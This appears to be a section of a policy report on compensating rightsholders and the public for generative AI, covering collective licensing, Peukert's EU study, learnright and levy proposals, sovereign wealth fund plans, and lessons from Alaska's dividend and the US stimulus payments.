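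Developers also want files as well as permission. *Generative AI Is Terrific, But Is It Really Legal?* (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2026) records Samuelson's observation at an event that publishers have the text of the books and authors generally don't. A publisher can therefore sell the text even if the law doesn't require a licence, whereas an author's permission is worth money only if the law requires one. The two American judges who ruled on training with books in 2025 both held that authors had no right to control a market for training licences. If higher courts agree, an opt-in licence for authors would have few buyers.

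Samuelson's other objections concern mandatory schemes. Owners might need an exemption from competition law before they could agree on prices. Large AI companies might welcome a fee that smaller rivals couldn't afford, and developers might move their training to countries that require no payment. Earlier American proposals failed. After the Google Books settlement collapsed, the Copyright Office proposed a collective licence for digitised books, and the overwhelming majority of responses were negative. Samuelson concludes that "transaction costs would likely swamp payouts".

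Matthew Sag, another copyright scholar, explains why payments to individuals might disappear. ASCAP, an American society that licenses public performances of music, pays members by cheque only once they have earned at least $100, and by direct deposit only once they have earned at least $1. It can pay members fairly because it has data on which songs people play. No comparable data exist for a model's answers, so Sag thinks a society for language models would have to divide its money equally among everyone with a possible claim. Most shares would then be smaller than the cost of paying them. Shares would also be small because models train on so much text. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.

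The collecting societies and their supporters reply that a licence doesn't have to cover the whole internet to be useful. Gervais and Finlay recommend direct deals for large catalogues and collective licences for owners who can't negotiate alone. They argue that a licence would give developers certainty while courts in different countries reach conflicting decisions. Samuelson herself estimated that the wait for the courts in the United States would last five to ten years. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025) argue more broadly in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* that collective licensing can serve both copyright owners and AI developers. Some advocates for publishers add that professionally produced work belongs to a manageable number of owners, and that developers could afford to license it.

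The reply is reasonable for books, journals and recorded music, where societies have decades of records. Gervais and Finlay accept, however, that societies would need clearer authority from their members for AI uses, and databases that can track and allocate those uses. They also exclude extended and mandatory licences from their argument, so it applies only to people who join a society.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sag and Samuelson ask whether licences could replace the free use of web-scale data, while the societies ask whether licences could pay professional authors and publishers. Both can be right, in which case developers would pay for a small, well-documented part of what they use and take the rest for free. Administrative costs also favour that outcome. The Anthropic settlement's administrator budgeted about $31 a book for handling owners it had never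 paid before, whereas ALCS can add a few pounds to a payment it already sends. Small payments are therefore practical for members but often not for owners a society has never paid, which gives societies a financial reason to prefer opt-in licences.

A levy on AI companies would make it simpler to collect the money, but somebody would still have to decide who should receive it. Under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the United States charged makers of digital audio recorders and tapes a fee and shared the proceeds among music copyright owners. Nobody had to license each copy. But the computer industry got hard drives excluded from the law, and home copying moved to computers, so the levy raised little. An AI levy would need a definition of AI that developers couldn't sidestep in the same way.

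### The European Parliament's resolution and its study

On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that favoured voluntary collective licences, negotiated sector by sector. According to Wolters Kluwer's summary, the resolution also asked the European Commission to propose full transparency obligations for AI providers and a presumption that those who don't comply have infringed copyright. It proposed that the EU's intellectual property office manage owners' opt-outs from data mining and help with the licensing. The resolution isn't binding, but the Commission was due to begin reviewing the 2019 copyright directive no sooner than June 2026.

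The Parliament had received different advice three months earlier, in a study that its legal affairs committee commissioned from Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) concluded that a mandatory licence would probably be best for society. Peukert argues that AI's value to its users, which recent estimates put at about ten times the AI industry's revenue, depends on a continuing supply of new, high-quality work. There is evidence that creators produce less after they learn that AI developers have trained on their work, and payment can restore their incentive. But AI companies would pass most of the royalty on to their customers, so Peukert wants an independent authority to set a rate that takes customers into account.

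He compares four policies with an economic model that includes the cost of opting in and out, how representative the remaining data would be, and the cost of running a licensing system. A mandatory licence performs best under most of the assumptions he tries, and readers can change the assumptions on a public dashboard. The table gives his main findings on training data and what each policy would mean for an owner who takes no action.

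| Policy | Effect on training data, according to Peukert | Money for an owner who does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Free use for training | Developers can use everything now, but new work may decline | None |
| Free use unless owners opt out | The supply shrinks as owners leave, and nothing funds new work | None |
| Opt-in licensing | High negotiating costs leave a patchy, unrepresentative selection | None |
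| Mandatory licence | Developers can use everything, and royalties fund new work | None unless the scheme finds the owner |

Peukert ranks free use with an opt-out, which is close to what the EU has now, as the worst policy. Opt-in licensing, which the Parliament preferred, at least pays those who take part, but developers may limit the cost by dealing only with a few large rights holders.

He judges a policy by whether it encourages future work, not whether it compensates people for past work. A licence that paid a few thousand prolific professionals could easily pass this test while missing millions of people whose old articles and posts had trained the models. A retired author who won't write another book has no claim under this test, whereas the Anthropic settlement paid for past copying and would treat that author like any other owner.

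Another advantage the study lists for the mandatory licence is that nobody needs to identify the rightsholders. That is true for the developer, who can use a work without knowing who wrote it, but the body that pays the royalties still has to know whom to pay. Peukert acknowledges that the payout system must be lean, or it will consume the money meant to encourage new work.

The mandatory licence also faces a legal problem in Europe. The Berne Convention allows exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases, and only if they neither conflict with the normal sale of a work nor unreasonably harm its author's interests. Wolters Kluwer argues that a mandatory licence could hardly meet these conditions and still be useful. If the licence covered only copying for training, a developer could still be liable when its model reproduced a passage, as a Munich court found in a case against OpenAI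 over song lyrics. If it also covered the output, it would compete with the authors' own sales and might break the treaty. A mandatory licence would also take away authors' right to refuse, which some would value more than a small royalty.

Peukert recommends paying owners through automated tools wherever possible, with collecting societies as the second-best option. His example is YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with copyrighted works and lets the owner either block a match or earn money from it. By 2021 it had processed hundreds of millions of claims, and owners had chosen to earn money in more than 90 percent of them. But Content ID can recognise a song only if someone has supplied a reference copy, and YouTube reserves the tool mainly for owners with large catalogues. It also works on videos that anyone can inspect, while the copying in AI training happens on a developer's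 servers.

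## Sharing AI's gains beyond rightsholders

AI also affects people who have no work to license. A call-centre worker may lose a job to a chatbot, and a household near a data centre may pay more for electricity. Benefit sharing, meaning any arrangement that passes part of the gains from AI to people who do not own AI companies, could reach some of them. Some proposals would pay people because they contributed to AI, some because AI harmed them, and others because they live in a particular country or are its citizens.

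### Payment for contribution

In 2019 California Governor Gavin Newsom called for a "data dividend" that would give consumers a share of the wealth companies make from their data. No law followed, and Newsom never settled how to measure each person's contribution.

In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license work for AI training that copyright holders would have alongside their existing rights. It would let them charge for training even if higher courts agree with the judges who have found such training lawful under copyright.

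The learnright would let owners charge for more uses of their work, but it would not add to the group of owners. Pasquale and his co-authors worry that AI trained on people's work may displace millions of workers. But an accountant's reports usually belong to the accountant's employer, so the employer would hold the learnright and could sell the reports to the developer whose product replaces the accountant. Novelists who assigned their copyright might lose out too, unless the law gave the new right to authors and stopped publishers from claiming it under old contracts.

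Owners might also receive very little. Pasquale and colleagues expect the market to produce reasonable royalties because AI can learn from many sources, but Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact in *Market Design for AI*. In their model, each creator's work is an imperfect signal of the best answer to a user's question, and one AI company buys the signals and combines them. Because the signals overlap, a creator who sells one also sells some of the information in other creators' work, which lowers the price for everyone.

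Paying each writer only for what their work adds to everyone else's can leave most of the combined value unpaid. Suppose ten writers produce equally accurate signals, and the errors in any two have a correlation of 0.5. If one signal has a precision (a measure of accuracy) of 1, nine together have 1.80 and all ten have 1.82, so a developer that already has nine gains only 0.02 from the tenth. If it pays every writer on that basis, the ten payments add up to a tenth of the value of the combined work. Farboodi and her co-authors therefore propose an intermediary that would negotiate for creators together and divide the royalties. It would work much like a collecting society and would also need to find the people it owes.

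A levy would avoid negotiation by charging AI companies a fee set by law. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has proposed putting the proceeds into the social and cultural funds that collecting societies already run for creators. Nobody would have to trace a payment to a particular book, but creators would probably have to apply for the money.

### When paid creators lose their customers

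Paying contributors could also change how many people still buy their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models an online marketplace, such as an image library, that sells two creators' work and offers an AI trained on it. One creator's work is better than the other's. Customers have different tastes, and each can buy from a creator, generate an image that matches their taste exactly, or do neither. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI images.

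Creators pay a fixed cost to stay on the platform, and each receives a share of the revenue from their own sales. A creator who leaves takes their training data with them, which makes the AI worse. The model compares two rules:

1. Without compensation, creators must allow training as a condition of using the platform, which keeps all the AI revenue.
2. With compensation, creators choose whether to allow training, and those who do divide a share of the AI revenue equally.

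The table shows one of the paper's numerical examples, scaled to 1,000 customers, with each price unit in the model set to $100. Creators receive 30 percent of the revenue from their own sales and, under the compensation rule, split 30 percent of the AI revenue.

| | Before AI | AI without compensation | AI with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the better creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
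| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the AI | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of a creator's image | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI image | | $55 | $55 |
| Better creator's profit | $2,600 | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Weaker creator's profit | $500 | $0 | $7,100 |
| Platform's profit | $10,600 | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Customers' gain beyond what they paid | $9,800 | $6,200 | $300 |

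Without compensation, the weaker creator stays only if sales cover the cost of staying. The platform needs that creator's data, so it keeps human work cheap enough to attract some buyers. With compensation, the creator's share of the AI revenue covers that cost. The platform can then raise the price of human work to $62.50 and move nearly everyone to the AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

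Both creators earn more under compensation, and the combined gain to creators, platform and customers also rises. Customers lose almost all of their gain, however, and in this example the platform would pay creators only if the law required it. As AI improves, the creators keep the same number of customers if there is no compensation, but under compensation the AI eventually takes the whole market and the creators' only income is from their data.

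The model doesn't include creators who get no compensation, but it suggests what would happen to them. Suppose a third photographer sells through the same platform, but an agency holds the right to the AI money. The platform's single price would rise for this photographer's images too, so the photographer would lose customers and have no AI income to make up for it. Photographers' assistants and stylists would be in a similar position, because they earn money from new shoots and have no share in the data. A photographer selling elsewhere might gain a few customers who dislike the platform's higher prices.

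Dividing compensation equally can support a displaced creator whose data add little to the AI. If the platform instead weights payments by how much each creator's data improve the AI, that creator may not earn enough to stay.

The result is theoretical, and it depends on the platform needing each creator's data. An image library may well need a steady supply of new pictures from its contributors. But a developer that has trained a general-purpose model on millions of books loses almost nothing when one novelist stops writing, so it already has no reason to protect that novelist's sales, and compensation would not change that. The result therefore gives little reason to refuse creators payment, but it does show that a scheme that pays some creators can make the people it leaves out worse off.

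### Payment for harm

A harm-based scheme would compensate people for harm AI caused them, whether or not it trained on their work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys recent American proposals, of which Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund comes closest to this approach. Technology companies would contribute to the fund, which would support workers, infrastructure and measures to reduce environmental damage.

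The fund could spend money on retraining without paying anyone directly. To compensate displaced workers individually, it would need to decide who had lost a job because of AI. The United States has made similar decisions about jobs lost to imports through Trade Adjustment Assistance. A group of workers, their union or their employer could ask the Department of Labor to certify that foreign competition had contributed to layoffs. Officials collected the evidence from the company, and each worker at a certified workplace could then apply for retraining and income support. The department's power to certify new groups lapsed in 2022.

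Certifying a whole workplace spares workers from proving the cause of their layoff, which most could not do. Officials can count imports, but they have no comparable count of the tasks AI has taken over. A company that cuts 200 customer-service jobs might credit AI to impress investors, or blame a weak market if citing AI meant paying into a fund. Freelancers who stop getting commissions have no layoff to certify. Graduates who can't find a first job because companies have stopped hiring juniors would have the hardest case, since they can't show that they lost anything.

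Some harms, such as higher electricity bills, are easier to trace. According to Faivre and Cen, the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A utility knows its customers and how much power each uses, so it could refund them through their bills without requiring claims. Tenants whose landlords pay the electricity bill would miss out. Ohio has tried to prevent the harm instead by making large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

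### Payment by residence or citizenship

Most of the prominent proposals of 2026 would pay people as members of a country. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed one, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June. It would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of each company. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would hold the shares. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on "direct payments to the American people" and on services such as health care and housing.

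A press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, puts the first payments at more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. The cash may be hard to raise because the bill bars distributions that would force the fund to sell shares. The companies would have to pay dividends of about 5 percent of their value, far more than large technology companies usually pay. Otherwise, Congress would have to find the money elsewhere or send smaller cheques.

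The bill is unlikely to pass, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It had no cosponsors when Fortune (2026) covered its introduction, and it has been in committee since June 18, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). But the idea has support beyond the left. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reported that President Trump had spoken favourably of a public "partnership" with AI companies.

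Trump's officials disagreed about how to share AI's gains. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, but only if a parent asks for it, so children whose parents never hear of the scheme would miss out.

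OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). According to The Next Web (2026), AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would send Americans the returns directly from its investments in AI firms and other businesses that adopt the technology. The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not specify how to finance the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory."

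According to Zuckerman (2026) in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since offered to contribute 5 percent of the company. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, and spending 5 percent of it annually would give each American about $7 each year. Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want a public shareholder as insurance against regulation and their own struggle to become profitable.

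Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among the other governments also building AI into their investment funds (Fortune, 2026). In August, British MP Liam Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) called for a fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth. Investment funds don't have to pay individuals, though. The Texas Permanent Fund, for example, is providing nearly $5 billion to the state's schools for the 2026–27 school year. Families don't have to claim that money, but it reaches only those with children in the schools.

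### The five conditions applied

The table applies the five conditions to one proposal of each kind. It assumes that Kelly's fund would pay displaced workers directly, which he may not intend.

| Condition | Learnright (contribution) | AI Horizon Fund (harm) | American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund (residence or citizenship) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Owners of copyrighted work | Workers in jobs or workplaces that officials recognise as affected | "The American people", which the bill does not define |
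| Right | A publisher or employer may hold it | Freelancers may not qualify as workers | Nobody needs to own anything |
| Filing | Owners license their work or join a society | Workers probably apply | Congress would decide |
| Proof | A developer used the work | AI caused the loss | Identity, and residence or citizenship |
| Delivery | Through a society, publisher or developer | Through employment or benefit records | Through tax, benefit or bank records |

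The wealth fund would not require people to own a right or prove that AI harmed them, the conditions ordinary people find hardest to meet. Who it would cover is still unsettled. In his press release, Sanders promises money to everyone in America, whereas OpenAI's proposal covers "every citizen", which would exclude the more than 12 million lawful permanent residents. Altman's 2021 plan would have paid only citizens over 18.

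### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the best-known universal payment from a public fund. The state invests part of its oil revenue and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. OpenAI's plan has been compared to the dividend, and Sanders's bill cites it as a precedent. But residents must apply for the dividend every year.

According to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, the state had 741,147 residents in 2024, received 666,213 applications and paid 624,489 people $1,702 each. The state had about 75,000 more residents than applications, and about 42,000 applications went unpaid.

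| Year | Applications as a share of population | Paid share of applications | People paid as a share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| 2010 | 94% | 95% | 90% |
| 2024 | 90% | 94% | 84% |

The state approved about the same share of applications throughout, so the decline since 2000 comes almost entirely from people not applying. The figures don't show why. Some nonapplicants were newcomers who didn't qualify, since an applicant must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. Others may have been eligible but missed the deadline or decided not to apply. The 84 percent is not a take-up rate, because its denominator includes people who didn't qualify.

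The residence test is the main source of paperwork. Applicants who spent more than 90 days outside Alaska during the year must report every absence, and the state accepts only certain reasons, such as full-time study or medical treatment. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that failing to disclose a reportable absence counts as fraud. People sentenced or imprisoned for a felony during the year also lose their dividend, and the state uses money withheld from them for prison health care and services for crime victims.

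Alaska reviewed 27 percent of dividend applications in 2023 and denied 23,388 of them, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). An applicant has 30 days to appeal and must pay $25 or request a low-income waiver. The division decided 2,944 informal appeals that year and reversed its decision in 1,616 of them, or 55 percent. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because appeals were few compared with denials and people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

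The deadline is also strict. The Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings (2025) upheld the denial of a woman's $1,702 dividend for 2024 because she had posted her application one day late. She had been ill, but the rules make an exception for illness only if it amounts to a disability and a health-care provider confirms it.

Children depend on an adult to apply for them. If nobody did, they can apply for the missed years themselves from the age of 18 until they turn 20. Only 145 people used this rule in 2023, but it is a useful model for other schemes because it protects people who lost money when somebody else failed to file. The AI settlements have no equivalent for an author whose publisher failed to register a book.

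Alaska's process costs little to run, and most people apply online. The division's administrative budget in 2023 was about $8.7 million, or $14 for each person paid, roughly 1 percent of that year's dividend. Checks for suspicious postmarks and changes of address saved about $653,000, although that is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the money paid out.

Alaska's legislature fixes the total for Permanent Fund dividends in advance. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2024 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount and Energy Relief* (2024) explains that the state divides the available money by the number of eligible applicants. Each eligible person who doesn't apply therefore slightly raises the dividend for those who do, just as each unclaimed book in the Anthropic settlement raises the payments for claimed books.

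The amount of Alaska's dividend also depends on politics and investment returns. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023. The $1,000 dividend for 2025 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). Payouts from a fund that held only AI companies would probably be even less predictable.

### The stimulus payments of 2020 and 2021

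The United States has also paid people without requiring most of them to apply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress approved three rounds of payments worth up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400 per adult, with additional money for children. The payments shrank for people with higher incomes, starting at $75,000 a year for a single person. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) calculated most of the payments from recent tax returns and sent the money to the bank account or address on file. The three rounds totaled $931 billion.

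By early June 2020, about ten weeks after Congress approved the first round of pandemic stimulus payments, the IRS had sent 159 million of them, worth more than $267 billion. It did much worse at reaching people who weren't in its records. Americans with very low incomes usually don't have to file a tax return, so many of the poorest people had to fill in an online form to be paid, while most middle-class people were paid automatically. This put the burden on the people with the most to gain, the opposite of what a useful obstacle should do.

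Better use of government records solved part of the problem with the 2020 stimulus payments. Officials first announced that retired people who received Social Security but didn't file taxes would have to submit a return, but within days they decided to use benefit records instead. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, estimated in June 2020 that 12 million other people might miss out because they didn't file taxes. About nine million of them received food aid or Medicaid, so state governments already had their details. The IRS didn't pay them automatically from those records. In September it mailed letters to about nine million people who might be eligible, asking them to claim.

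Two years later, the GAO reported that nine to ten million eligible people were still missing at least one payment. They could claim the money by filing a tax return, but only for about three years after the original due date. In December 2024 the IRS announced that it would automatically pay about $2.4 billion to a million people who had filed 2021 returns without claiming what they were owed. It could do this because it had their returns. People who had never filed had until April 15, 2025 to claim the third payment, and after that the Treasury kept any unclaimed money.

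In the spring of 2020 the government sent nearly four million people prepaid debit cards in plain envelopes, and some recipients threw them away as junk mail. The first round of payments excluded most people without a Social Security number and, in many cases, spouses who had one but had filed a joint return with them. Congress later relaxed the rule for the spouses. The IRS also refused to pay prisoners until a federal judge ordered it to.

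Alaska pays its dividend only to people who apply. The IRS sent stimulus payments to most people automatically, but the people it missed were disproportionately poor. An AI dividend could pay everyone in tax or benefit records automatically and keep an application open for many years for everyone else.

### What automatic payment costs

Automatic systems pay some people by mistake. The GAO found that by April 30, 2020, the government had sent almost 1.1 million stimulus payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, to people who had died. That was a serious failure, since another federal agency held fuller records of deaths. Even so, the mistaken payments made up less than 1 percent of all payments and were far fewer than the number of people who received nothing. As with the Anthropic payments, such errors would matter more if the awards were large.

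Universal payments are also small, though they reach nearly everyone. A customer-service worker who lost a $50,000 salary would recover about 2 percent of it from Sanders's $1,030 payment. If the $350 billion went only to five million people who had lost their jobs to AI, each would receive $70,000, but the scheme would have to identify them using evidence that many people don't have.

Universal payments can leave poor people worse off if the payments count as income. Some public benefits have an income limit, so a person could gain a $1,312 dividend and lose more in food aid. Alaska set aside $17.8 million in 2023 to protect people on public assistance from such losses. A federal dividend would need similar protection, or a law stating that the payment doesn't count as income for these benefits.

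Automatic payments also reduce privacy, a harm that is harder to measure in money. To reach everyone automatically, a government must combine tax, benefit, address and death records into something close to a population register, which could then be used for other purposes. In 2025 the IRS agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of some taxpayers. An immigrant who is eligible for a payment may reasonably avoid any scheme that requires an address, so the poorest and least secure people could again miss out. The September 11 fund obtained a promise that officials would not use claims against undocumented families, and a law creating an AI dividend could include the same protection.

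Automatic payments also aren't tied to what each person contributed. A novelist whose books trained a model would receive the same cheque as a neighbour who has never written anything. To the novelist, this may look like compensation that mostly goes to other people. The argument in Sanders's bill is that AI draws on the work of hundreds of millions of people over generations, which makes it a public resource like Alaska's oil. That is a good reason to pay everyone something, but it doesn't explain why a living author should have no further claim against a company that copied their books. A government could have both a dividend and a licence.

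Alaska's first dividend plan paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in the state since 1959, partly to recognize what long-term residents had contributed. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), holding that a state could not divide benefits among its citizens according to their past contributions. Since then, every eligible Alaskan has received the same amount. The ruling concerned unequal treatment of newer and longer-term residents, so it would not stop Congress from paying authors for their books. But it illustrates how hard it is to defend a measure of contribution as crude as years of residence.

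### People outside every national scheme

The findings in Sanders's bill base the public's claim on humanity's collective intelligence and conclude that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go to Americans. A Brazilian blogger whose posts trained a model would receive nothing, despite contributing in the same way as an American blogger. A Kenyan who labelled training data or a Filipino call-centre worker replaced by a chatbot would also get nothing. OpenAI's paper focuses on the United States too, although The Decoder quotes its statement that "the solutions must ultimately be global".

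National governments have understandable reasons to pay their own residents. They can tax companies based in their territory, they answer to their own voters, and they know where those voters live. Extending the payment worldwide would also shrink it, since Sanders's $350 billion divided among about 8.2 billion people is $43 each per year. That would mean little to most Americans, but it is about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day.

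Delivering a share of AI's gains would be difficult because many countries lack complete tax or population records, but there are other ways to reach people. In 2020, Togo's government paid informal workers through their mobile phones after they registered with a voter card. They didn't need a tax return, but the program missed people who had no card or no access to a phone.

A global payment that didn't rely on government records would need another way to stop people from claiming twice. World, which Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, and its founders suggested that it could one day help distribute income from AI. Kenya suspended its scans in 2023 over privacy and security concerns, and Spain's data-protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024. Requiring people to give a company an eye scan is also a lot to ask for a $43 payment.

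Countries without large AI companies could raise money themselves by taxing AI services sold to their residents. Faivre and Cen consider consumption taxes among other instruments. In a country of 50 million people that buys $1 billion of AI services a year, a 10 percent tax would raise $100 million a year, or $2 per person, though the companies may recover some of it by raising their prices.

Such a tax would do nothing for many of the workers affected in other countries. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an American chatbot, the chatbot is sold in the United States. The Philippines loses the jobs and the income tax on the wages, but has no sale to tax. The American government could tax the sale, but under the current proposals it would share the money with the bank's customers, not the former call centre workers.
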